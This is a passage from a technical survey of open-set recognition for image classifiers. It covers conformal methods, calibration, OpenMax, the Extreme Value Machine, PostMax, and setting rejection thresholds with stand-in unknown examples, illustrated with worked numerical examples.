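To see why this works, suppose the next label is new. The new input is then one of $M_1+1$ examples, out of $n+1$, whose label occurs only once. By exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that the last example has a unique label equals the expected share of examples with unique labels. The formula is close to $M_1/n$, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species.

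This p-value is the same for every input, so Xie and colleagues also use the features. They train a model on the common classes, those with at least two examples, and measure how closely an input resembles them. The numerator counts only the single-example labels whose example resembles the common classes at least as closely as the new input does. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and 99 people appear only once. The simple p-value is 0.10 for every new photograph. If a new photograph resembles the common classes more closely than all but four of those 99 people's photographs do, its p-value falls to 5/1,001, or 0.005, and the method can leave out the joker.

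A small p-value is now a reason to accept the input, the reverse of the earlier tests. If the method omits the joker only when the p-value is at most 0.02, then at most 2% of all inputs will have a new label and no joker. How tightly this limits false acceptance depends on how common new labels are. If 10% of inputs have new labels, the method falsely accepts at most 20% of them, but if only 2% do, it could accept them all without violating the guarantee.

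The full method divides the total error $\alpha$ among three tasks: choosing among the old labels, omitting the joker and returning the joker alone. Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the labelled data. The proof requires a division fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that choosing it this way can invalidate the proof. The evidence for the tuned version therefore comes from experiments.

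The first experiment used 2,000 labelled examples simulated from the Dirichlet process, with values of $\theta$ up to 1,000. At $\theta = 1{,}000$, a third of new inputs have new labels. Ordinary conformal sets fell below their 90% target as new labels became more common, while the sets with jokers stayed on target. The second experiment drew between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled images from photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80%. Ordinary sets missed the target when there were few labelled images, while the sets with jokers met it at every sample size. Using photographs of people who rarely appeared in the data for training instead of calibration, with weights to correct for the uneven split, made the sets considerably smaller.

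The method produces sets rather than accept-or-reject decisions, so someone must still decide what to do with a photograph whose set contains three names and a joker. Xie and colleagues also note that their sets can be larger than necessary, because the proof adds the three error allowances as if the errors never overlapped.

The assumption about new classes seems reasonable for celebrities but would often fail for plankton. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 calibration images from ten classes, each with many examples. No label occurs only once, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is 1/1,001 for every image and the joker almost never appears. The method would assign nearly every bubble to a plankton class. The laboratory chose the ten classes, so the labelled images contain no information about how often bubbles will turn up. The absence of rare classes would be good evidence that new ones were unlikely if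 new classes arrived in the same way as the old ones.

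## Turning scores into probabilities of membership

Known data can guarantee a false rejection rate but not a false acceptance rate. A tempting way out is to convert the score into the probability that an input belongs to a known class. If that probability were accurate, the costs alone would determine the threshold. With $c_R$ and $c_A$ again as the costs of a false rejection and a false acceptance, the cheapest rule rejects an input when

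$$P(\text{known} \mid s) < \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_R}$$

If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the rule rejects everything with a probability below 80%, whatever the model or score. By Bayes' rule, however, the probability is

$$P(\text{known} \mid s) = \frac{(1-\pi)\, p_K(s)}{(1-\pi)\, p_K(s) + \pi\, p_U(s)}$$

Known examples provide $p_K$, but not the prevalence $\pi$ or the distribution $p_U$ of unknown scores. Several methods produce numbers between 0 and 1 without using $\pi$ or $p_U$, so those numbers must be something other than probabilities of membership.

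### Being right and being known

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They assume that the data used for calibration come from the same distribution as later inputs. Conventional calibration methods all make closed-set assumptions, as *MetaMax* (2022) points out, so what they estimate is the chance of a correct name given that the input is known. When unknown classes can appear, this is only one of two factors:

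$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{known, confidence}) \times P(\text{known} \mid \text{confidence})$$

The plankton classifier gave 28% of images from the held-back categories a winning probability above 0.90. Suppose that 90% of known images also exceed 0.90 and that the classifier names 98% of those correctly. If 1% of all images come from unknown categories, a label with confidence above 0.90 is right 98% of the time. This falls to 95% if 10% of images are unknown and to 75% if half are, even though the classifier's calibration on known images is the same in all three cases. *Learning and the Unknown* also distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones.

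### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, passes a single score through an S-shaped curve. For an OOD score, this gives

$$\hat{P}(\text{unknown} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The builder chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. Those examples must include unknowns, because otherwise every label is the same and the fit pushes every probability of membership toward 1.

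In the earlier normal model, with known scores from $N(0,1)$ and unknown scores from $N(2,1)$, the curve is exact when $a = 2$ and $b = -2 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. If a builder fits it to equal numbers of known and unknown examples, an input that scores 1.64 gets a 78% probability of being unknown. If only 1% of inputs in use are unknown, the true probability is 3.5%. Someone who knows the prevalence can correct this by subtracting 4.6 from $b$. The corrected curve crosses 50% at a score of 3.30, the best threshold found earlier for that prevalence when both kinds of error count equally. But if the real unknowns score 1 on average instead of 2, the slope is wrong too, and the builder can't detect this from the known data.

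Provided $a$ is positive, the curve rises everywhere, so Platt scaling preserves the order of inputs and the AUROC.

Temperature scaling works on all the logits at once. It divides them by a single number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)}(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the classifier less confident. Changing $T$ does not change the predicted classes, because the largest logit stays the largest. The builder picks the $T$ that makes the true labels of held-out examples from known classes most probable.

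Guo and colleagues measured the result with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) warn in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the calibration set is too small and the classifier makes no mistakes on it, the fit pushes $T$ towards zero and makes overconfidence worse.

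Although temperature scaling preserves the order of classes within an image, it can change the order of images under maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes:

| Image | Class probabilities at $T = 1$ | Highest at $T = 0.3$ | Highest at $T = 1$ | Highest at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
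| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

Image A ranks as the most familiar at $T = 1$, but B ranks above it at $T = 0.3$, and C ranks above B at $T = 3$. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends on the gap between the top two logits, which is small for A. At very high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. With only two classes, both gaps give the same ranking, and changing the temperature cannot change the order. Ranking images by their maximum logit also gives the same order at any temperature.

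Temperature scaling usually reorders inputs too little to matter. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers of African and Swedish animals on species missing from their training data. Temperature scaling raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.9313 to 0.9315 for the African classifier and from 0.9122 to 0.9124 for the Swedish one. Extreme temperatures can have a larger effect. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), the AUROC for distinguishing correct and incorrect predictions fell from 0.841 to 0.789 when $T$ was raised from 1 to about 15.

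Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach a similar conclusion for classifiers that may abstain on known inputs. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but did little to improve the choice of which images to abstain on. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, because it changed how the images were ranked. They also advise against histogram binning, which calibrates scores by giving all those within a range the same value, because the rule must then choose among tied inputs at random.

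### Open space risk

The penalty that Scheirer and colleagues placed on naming known classes far from the training data does not depend on $p_U$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the rule names a known class and 0 where it rejects. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the open space, meaning the region far from any known example, and let $S_o$ be a ball that contains both the open space and the known examples. The open space risk is

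$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Open-space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. The best rule minimises the sum of this risk and a multiple of the error on the training data.

Suppose the known examples fill a disc of radius 1 in the plane, and everything else within a radius of 10 is open space. A rule that accepts the whole area has an open space risk of 99%. One that accepts everything within a radius of 2 has a risk of 75%, and one that accepts only the disc has a risk of zero.

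The definition doesn't require a guess about how often unknowns occur, but it measures area or volume, so a million bubbles inside the disc would add nothing to the risk. In effect, it replaces $p_U$ with volume, as though unknowns were spread evenly through space. Re-encoding the inputs also changes volumes, just as it changes densities.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argue that a threshold on softmax probability does not limit open space risk, because the highest class probability can stay high far from the training data. They wanted a score that decreases with distance from known examples, and used extreme value theory to choose its shape. Under fairly mild conditions, the largest or smallest of many values approximately follows one of a few families of distributions, including the Weibull, much as averages approximately follow a normal distribution under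 the central limit theorem.

### OpenMax

The resulting method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. For each known class, it takes the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images, averages them, and measures each image's distance from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances only, 20 of them in the main experiments. A new image at distance $d_j$ from the average of class $j$ gets an outlier value

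$$F_j = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d_j - u_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

where $u_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ are the fitted shift, scale and shape. The value is zero for distances below $u_j$ and approaches 1 for an image much farther out than the class's own outliers.

OpenMax next revises the $\alpha$ largest logits. It subtracts a fraction $\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_i$ of the $i$-th largest logit from that logit, and the sum of the subtracted amounts becomes the logit of the unknown class. Softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities. The rule rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

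(The weight formula printed in the paper has $e^{-(\dots)}$ where the text calls for the Weibull distribution function, $1 - e^{-(\dots)}$. Anyone who copied it would penalise typical images and spare the outliers. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) describes the step as the text does.)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image of a bubble logits of 8 for copepod, 0 for water flea and 4 for snail. Softmax gives copepod a probability of 0.98. But copepod images average 10, 4 and 0 on these logits, so they usually look a little like water fleas and not at all like snails. The bubble's distance from that average is $\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2 + 4^2} = 6$. Suppose its distance from the snail average is 9, and both classes have a shift of 3, a scale of 2 and a shape of 2. With $\alpha = 3$, the calculation runs as follows.

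| Class | Logit | Outlier value | Share lost | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copepod | 8 | 0.895 | 60% | 3.23 | 0.05 |
| Snail | 4 | 1.000 | 33% | 2.67 | 0.03 |
| Water flea | 0 | Not needed | 0% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unknown | – | – | – | 6.10 | 0.92 |

OpenMax rejects the bubble, but this result depends heavily on the Weibull fit. With a scale of 4 instead of 2, copepod would have a probability of 0.86 and the unknown class would have 0.09.

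OpenMax combines logits with distances, so it can change the ranking as well as the scale. Bendale and Boult tested it on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the thousand known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did at its best threshold. On the wildlife images of Huo and colleagues, OpenMax had a slightly lower AUROC than MSP for the African classifier (0.925 against 0.931) and a slightly higher one for the Swedish classifier (0.916 against 0.912).

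### The Extreme Value Machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, build the classifier itself from extreme value theory. They state that nobody can model the true probabilities of class membership when some classes are unknown. Their method instead estimates how far a class extends before it reaches neighbouring classes.

For each training example $x_i$, it finds the nearest examples from *other* known classes and halves their distances, since the boundary between two points lies halfway. It fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances and defines an inclusion function

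$$\Psi_i(x) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

A class's score for a new input is the largest inclusion value among the class's examples, or the average of the few largest. The rule assigns the input to the class with the highest score if that score is at least $\delta$, and otherwise rejects it. To save memory, the method discards examples that others in the same class already cover.

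If the nearest water fleas are about 10 units from a copepod example, the half-distances are about 5. With a scale of 5 and a shape of 4, an input 2.5 units from the example gets an inclusion value of 0.94, and one 7.5 units away gets 0.006. If the nearest other class were instead 40 units away, the scale would be 20, and the input at 7.5 units would get 0.98. The copepod class would expand into the empty space around it, even though neither the copepods nor the input had changed. This seems reasonable if unknowns rarely occur in that space, but we can't determine that from the known classes.

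### PostMax

PostMax, the method of Cruz and colleagues, starts from the finding that, in large networks trained on ImageNet, unknown images tend to produce larger feature vectors than known ones, not smaller ones as in earlier work on small datasets. For one class, the feature vectors of known images had an average magnitude of 3.5, while those of unknown images that the network assigned to it averaged between 5.3 and 5.9, depending on the dataset. Large features can produce large logits, so PostMax divides the top logit by the magnitude of the features:

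$$\ell(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

The ratio averaged 2.6 for the known images and between 1.5 and 1.8 for the unknown ones. If the final layer is linear, with weights $w_k$ and no constant term, the ratio equals $\lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of the top class. PostMax therefore uses the direction of the features but not their magnitude.

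The second step fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the ratios of all correctly classified training images. Its distribution function converts the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Psi(\ell) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ set the location, scale and shape. The rule accepts an image if this number is at least the threshold.

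With one of the ImageNet networks, PostMax averaged an AUROC of 0.91 over seven sets of unknown images, compared with 0.85 for MSP and 0.80 for the maximum logit. This gain must come from dividing by the magnitude, because the Pareto step cannot account for any of it. The Pareto distribution function is strictly increasing within the fitted range, so it leaves the ranking unchanged there, and outside that range it can only create ties.

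PostMax had the highest AUROC (0.942) of the nine methods that Huo and colleagues tried on the African classifier. On the Swedish classifier, its AUROC was only 0.806, compared with 0.912 for MSP. They suggest that the Pareto distribution remains relevant only for samples from the distribution it was fitted to. But by the earlier argument, a poor fit would lower the AUROC only if many of the ratios fell outside the fitted range. More likely, the ratio itself separated known from unknown animals less well.

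### Are these proper probabilities?

Cruz and colleagues say that PostMax maps logits into "proper probabilities". This is true in the sense that, if the fit is good, $\Psi(\ell)$ is the share of correctly classified known images with a lower ratio. But a typical image of this kind then gets only 0.5, and half get less. The number is close in meaning to a conformal p-value, but it lacks the guarantee because it comes from training images and an assumed distribution.

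PostMax's output can be far from the probability of membership because it doesn't account for how common unknown images are. Suppose an image gets 0.05, and an unknown image is ten times as likely as a known one to get a value near 0.05. The image has a 91% chance of belonging to a known class if 1% of all inputs are unknown, but only a 9% chance if half are.

The Extreme Value Machine's inclusion value estimates the probability that the boundary with other known classes lies farther out than the input. OpenMax computes its unknown probability by applying a softmax to heuristically adjusted logits, and no theorem connects this probability to the frequency of unknowns.

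Rudd and colleagues also acknowledge that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose the tail size, the number of extreme values to fit. Their search selected 75 for a dataset of letters, or 0.5% of the training examples, but 33,998 for ImageNet, or about half of the training examples. They argue that the two sizes are similar relative to the number of features and classes. That may be true, but it doesn't justify treating half the data as extreme. Bendale and Boult chose a tail size of 20 because their method rejected too many known images with larger tails.

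PostMax avoids this choice by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the ratios from all correctly classified examples. However, the theorem behind that distribution applies only to values above a sufficiently high threshold. The distribution's density can only rise, fall or stay level across its range, so it cannot match ratios that cluster around a typical value. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues more broadly that applying extreme-value analysis to the scores of deep networks lacks a theoretical foundation.

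All three methods still need a threshold, and the thresholds in use show that nobody treats the outputs as literal probabilities. On the letters, Rudd and colleagues set $\delta$ with a formula based on the number of classes in the test, including the unknown ones:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 15}{15 + 26}}\right) \approx 0.07$$

for 15 known classes and 26 in total. If 0.07 were a true probability of membership, this cut-off would make sense only if a false rejection were about 13 times as bad as a false acceptance. Someone using the classifier would not know the number of unknown classes either. For ImageNet, they instead treated some known classes as unknown and searched for the best $\delta$ between 0.05 and 0.3.

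Bendale and Boult tune the threshold $\epsilon$, the tail size and $\alpha$ on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes. They kept $\epsilon$ because some unknown images have logits close to a class average, and OpenMax would accept them without a threshold. Cruz and colleagues also use stand-in unknown images to set PostMax's threshold, although fitting the model requires only known images.

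### Calibration when unknown classes are present

A classifier that is calibrated on known inputs and assigns a known class to every input will be overconfident when some inputs are unknown. It gets every unknown input wrong, so its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy by the prevalence of unknowns times its average confidence on them. The plankton classifier's average confidence on held-back categories was 0.71, so if 40% of inputs were unknown, the gap would be 0.28. Raising the temperature would narrow the gap, but only by making the classifier underconfident on known images.

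Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) measured the effect in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes, tested them on all ten, and repeated this five times. They also used photographs of house numbers. The table shows the ECE for one network design, with temperatures fitted to held-out training data.

| Test | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
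|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unknown classes | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Unknown classes, threshold on MSP | 0.346 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 0.204 |
| Unknown classes, OpenMax | 0.335 | 0.197 | 0.224 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error on CIFAR-10 when every class was known, but removed only a third of it when some classes were unknown. It made little difference on house numbers with unknown classes. OpenMax has an explicit unknown class, but this did not solve the problem. Before scaling, OpenMax's ECE was about the same as the simple threshold's.

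More recent work focuses on unknown classes that resemble known ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) make small changes to a network's parameters, measure how much its predictions vary, and train a separate detector that uses this variation. In their paper on near-known unknowns, Chen and colleagues instead test whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class. They combine evidence local to that class with a global measure of what the known data leave unexplained, and set the balance between the two using only known examples. At matched rates of rejecting known inputs, this substantially reduced confident false acceptances on birds, aircraft and a difficult set of ImageNet classes. Both methods add information that rescaling the original confidence cannot provide.

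## Setting the threshold with stand-in unknowns

Known examples do not show how many unknown inputs a threshold will accept, and rescaling the score does not help. A common remedy is to collect stand-ins for the real unknowns and choose the threshold that best separates them from the known classes. Bendale and Boult did this for OpenMax, and Cruz and colleagues for PostMax. How well the threshold works depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the unknowns that later turn up, and on the share of stand-ins in the tuning data.

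### Where stand-ins come from

The known classes can supply stand-in unknowns. With ten plankton classes, a builder can train ten classifiers, each on a different set of nine, and treat images of the omitted class as unknown. The final classifier, trained on all ten classes, may score images on a different scale, so it is safer to carry over a rejection rate than a threshold. If the best thresholds in the ten rounds reject a median of 8% of known images, the builder can set the final threshold to reject 8% of the calibration images.

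Systems that compare inputs with stored examples don't need this retraining. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* leaves some of the people in the validation set unenrolled and uses their scans as stand-ins. The paper suggests limiting the share of stand-ins accepted, which does identify a threshold. It also suggests trying a range of thresholds and keeping the one that maximises a measure such as AUROC, but AUROC is the same at every threshold, so it can't be used to choose one.

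Held-out classes are realistic in that they share the camera and lighting of the known classes, but they represent only unknowns of the same general kind. In Chen and colleagues' plankton study, the classifier was more confident on bubbles and fibres than on organisms outside its known classes. A laboratory that held out only organisms would therefore probably underestimate the number of false acceptances.

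Other datasets are a second source and are easy to obtain, but some of their images may show known classes. Cruz and colleagues note that a label in the outside collection may coincide with a known class, or a known object may appear in the background. One of their test collections, NINCO, contains 5,879 images that its creators checked individually for this reason.

Such contamination distorts the measured error rates. In the earlier normal model, where known scores follow $N(0,1)$ and unknown scores $N(2,1)$, a threshold of 1.00 accepts 15.9% of unknowns. If a tenth of the stand-ins really belong to known classes, the measured rate is 22.7%. A builder who wants to accept at most 20% of unknowns would then tighten the threshold unnecessarily.

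A third option is to make stand-ins artificially. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes 100 known examples and creates 100 synthetic ones by mixing pairs of the known examples and adding noise. It uses these examples to decide how many logits its score should include, but they could also be used to set a threshold.

Artificial examples may be too easy to reject. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to make images that a second cannot tell from real ones. In *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2022) found that these images did not challenge a classifier much, because fooling the second network is different from fooling the classifier. They therefore trained another network, called Copycat, to imitate the classifier's features, and its fakes often landed deep inside the known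 classes.

The classifier then trains on these hard fakes with a softened label that gives half of the probability to the original class and spreads the other half evenly over all $K$ classes. The highest target probability is therefore $0.5 + 0.5/K$, or 0.583 for six classes. Moon and colleagues subtract 0.05 from this value and use the result as the threshold, rejecting any image whose highest predicted probability is below it. On four of five benchmarks, the F1 score (averaged over the classes, with "unknown" as an extra class) was within 0.005 of the score with the best threshold. On handwritten digits, it was 0.017 lower. These are impressive results for a rule that needs no search. However, Moon and colleagues say only that subtracting 0.05 worked well in all their experiments, so the test results may have influenced the choice.

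A classifier's mistakes can also stand in for unknowns. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, sets the threshold where it best separates correct from incorrect predictions on validation data. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent wrong labels, but it is a weaker guide to unknown classes, because a bubble that the classifier confidently labels a copepod may look nothing like a typical mistake.

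### The search

Once the builder has known examples and stand-ins, finding the threshold is simple. Dang and colleagues describe the standard exhaustive search, which goes back to work on text filtering in 2001:

1. Compute the score of every example in the tuning set.
2. Sort the scores.
3. Choose a measure of how good a set of decisions is.
4. Calculate the measure for a cut at every position in the sorted list.
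5. Find the position with the best value and put the threshold just past it.

No other thresholds need checking, because moving a threshold between two neighbouring scores changes no decisions.

Suppose five known images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and the classifier mislabels the one at 0.35. Three stand-ins score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. The measure is the share of all images that are either known images accepted with the right label or stand-ins rejected. The last column gives this share when only 10% of images are unknown.

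| Accept scores up to | Known images named correctly | Stand-ins rejected | Correct in the tuning set | Correct at 10% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 8 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 8 | 46% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 8 | 61% |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 8 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 57% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 5 of 8 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 72% |

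The best threshold lies between 0.20 and 0.30 in the tuning set, but between 0.60 and 0.80 at a prevalence of 10%. A builder who counts correct decisions is treating the proportion of stand-ins in the tuning set as the prevalence, although that proportion usually reflects only how many images were easy to get. The builder can correct this by weighting the two groups by their expected shares in use, or by minimising the expected cost $C(t)$ from earlier.

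The choice of measure can also produce absurd thresholds. Suppose 80% of the tuning examples should be rejected. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89, because 80% of the rejections are correct and no example that should be rejected is missed. A threshold that catches 75% of those examples and wrongly rejects only 5% of the others has an F1 of 0.85, so choosing the threshold with the higher F1 means rejecting everything.

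### Stand-ins that are too easy or too hard

The difficulty of the stand-ins determines which kind of error the threshold produces more often. In the normal model, suppose the real unknowns have an average score of 2, half of all inputs are unknown and both errors are equally bad. Suppose also that the builder tunes the threshold on stand-ins with a different average score.

| Average score of stand-ins | Chosen threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate for the real unknowns | All errors |
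|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too hard) | 0.50 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 (too easy) | 1.50 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| 4 (much too easy) | 2.00 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 26.1% |

Moderately wrong stand-ins add only three percentage points to the total error, but they change the mix of errors a great deal. Hard stand-ins lead to needless rejections and easy ones to false acceptances. Stand-ins that are somewhat too hard are therefore the better choice when false acceptances are the greater concern.

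The false acceptance rate measured on the tuning data is also misleading. With stand-ins that average 4, the builder measures 2.3%, but the real rate is 50%.

### Keeping tuning classes out of the test

A test can detect this gap only if its unknown classes are absent from the tuning data. A laboratory that tunes a threshold on some bubble images and tests it on others learns how well the threshold rejects bubbles, but not how well it rejects bivalves. In the normal model, a threshold tuned on a class whose scores average 2 accepts 15.9% of new images from that class but 50% of images from a class whose scores average 1.

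Published tests don't always use different unknown classes for validation and testing. In experiments on industrial network traffic, Zhao and colleagues split the samples of each unknown class between validation and test sets in a ratio of 1:4. They used validation performance to choose four settings for each dataset, including a threshold. Their results therefore apply to a user who already has labelled examples of the unknown classes that will appear, and who could train the classifier to recognise them instead.

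*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) chooses a threshold that catches, for example, 95% of the unknown *test* data. This is acceptable for comparing scores at a common point, but nobody could set such a threshold before deployment.

The plankton laboratory could instead tune the threshold on five of its ten held-back categories and test it on the other five, then repeat with different splits. The number of categories matters more than the number of images. A thousand images of bubbles give a precise false acceptance rate for bubbles, but they are evidence about only one unknown class.

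### Operational Open-Set Accuracy

Cruz and colleagues built this separation into a metric. They wanted to know how well a method would perform for an engineer who has to choose a threshold before seeing the real unknowns. Let $\text{CCR}(t)$ be the share of known inputs that the rule accepts and names correctly, and let $w$ be the weight on known inputs. Open-set accuracy is

$$\text{OSA}(t) = w\,\text{CCR}(t) + (1-w)\,\bigl(1-\text{FA}(t)\bigr)$$

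In most of their experiments, $w$ is the known share of the images, so OSA is the share of all images that the rule handles correctly. Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA) takes the threshold from one set of data and the accuracy from another:

$$\text{OOSA} = \text{OSA}_{\text{test}}(t^*), \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t\, \text{OSA}_{\text{tuning}}(t)$$

The difference between OOSA and the highest value of $\text{OSA}_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy the method loses by not using the best threshold for the test.

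In the main experiment, the known classes were the thousand standard ImageNet classes. The tuning set contained 10,000 images of these classes from ImageNetV2, a later collection designed to match the original, and 9,800 stand-ins from 21K-P Hard, a set of other ImageNet categories close in meaning to the known ones. Cruz and colleagues chose these stand-ins because they are difficult. The test used five groups of 10,000 original validation images and seven collections of unknowns, including scenes, textures, plants and animals, and 21K-P Easy, an easier set of ImageNet categories.

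The first experiment compared five scores on two networks, Hiera-H and ConvNeXtV2-H. PostMax, which divides the top logit by the size of the feature vector, had the highest OOSA in all 14 combinations of network and test collection. A second experiment reversed the roles of the data, tuning on 50,000 original validation images and 50,000 from 21K-P Easy, then testing on ImageNetV2 and unknowns that included 21K-P Hard.

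The table shows some of the results for Hiera-H. The NNGuide score is energy multiplied by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images. The last column shows the accuracy of rejecting every image, which equals the share of unknowns in the test set.

| Stand-ins | Test unknowns | MSP: AUROC, OOSA | NNGuide: AUROC, OOSA | PostMax: AUROC, OOSA | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
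| Hard | Places | 0.83, 0.754 | 0.85, 0.745 | 0.89, 0.785 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 21K-P Easy | 0.79, 0.740 | 0.80, 0.744 | 0.86, 0.818 | 0.83 |
| Easy | Places | 0.83, 0.748 | 0.87, 0.766 | 0.90, 0.801 | 0.50 |
| Easy | 21K-P Hard | 0.73, 0.673 | 0.68, 0.535 | 0.77, 0.634 | 0.83 |

On Places, a collection of scenes, NNGuide ranked images better than MSP but made slightly worse decisions when the stand-ins were hard. Part of the reason may be that AUROC penalises a score for rating a mislabelled known image as unusual, while OSA counts such an image as an error whether or not the rule rejects it. But NNGuide also scored slightly higher, 0.76 to 0.75, on a measure that requires correct names and averages over thresholds, so the particular threshold must have mattered too. With easy stand-ins, NNGuide also made better decisions, but that experiment used different known images as well, so the stand-ins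 may not be the only cause.

The reversal on 21K-P Hard is larger. PostMax led MSP by 0.77 to 0.73 on AUROC but lost by 0.634 to 0.673 on decisions, and the same happened with the other network. Cruz and colleagues connect the result to using easy stand-ins for a hard test. That is plausible, because easy stand-ins lead to lenient thresholds, but the share of unknown images also changed, from half in tuning to 83% in the test. At 83%, lowering the false acceptance rate by one point offsets a loss of almost five points in correctly named known images, so a stricter threshold has a large advantage. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

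The last column also shows that, with 83% unknowns, a rule that rejects every input would have beaten all five methods on both ImageNet sets. An OOSA figure therefore means little without the share of unknowns in the test set. The comparison doesn't make the methods useless, since no one would use a rule that rejects everything.

Thresholds were also chosen with different values of $w$, the weight on known images. At $w = 0.29$, the maximum logit and SCALE, a score based on rescaled logits, both had an average accuracy of 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the seven datasets. At $w = 0.20$, MSP had the same average and standard deviation. Rejecting every image would produce these same values, so the chosen thresholds probably rejected everything. PostMax still averaged 0.66 at $w = 0.17$.

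Cruz and colleagues conclude that harder stand-ins generally give better performance, but their tables do not clearly support this. On the six test collections common to both experiments, PostMax did better with the easy stand-ins in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the result for MSP depended on the network. The known images also changed between the experiments, which again complicates the comparison. Still, most of these collections are easier than 21K-P Hard, so stand-ins from that set may have been too hard for them.

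### Known and unforeseen threats

Dang and colleagues studied what happens when the builder doesn't know which kind of problem to expect. Like Guérin and colleagues before them, they aimed to detect misclassifications rather than unknown classes. They tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two network designs and four scores (MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box). Each was tested against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three changes in image quality such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause mistakes.

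For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four kinds of data:

| Tuning data | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | The builder has no examples of any threat |
| Ordinary images and the target threat | The builder has identified the threat in advance |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | The builder has collected generic problems |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The target is one of many problems in the collection |

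Even the ordinary images include some to reject, because the classifiers make mistakes on them. The CIFAR-10 networks, for instance, mislabelled 7% or 8%.

Because plain F1 had rejected everything in 116 of the 864 initial runs, Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. They kept F1 but repeated examples from the smaller group until the tuning set was roughly balanced, or they replaced F1 with the geometric mean

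$$g = \sqrt{\text{share of wrong predictions rejected} \times \text{share of right predictions accepted}}$$

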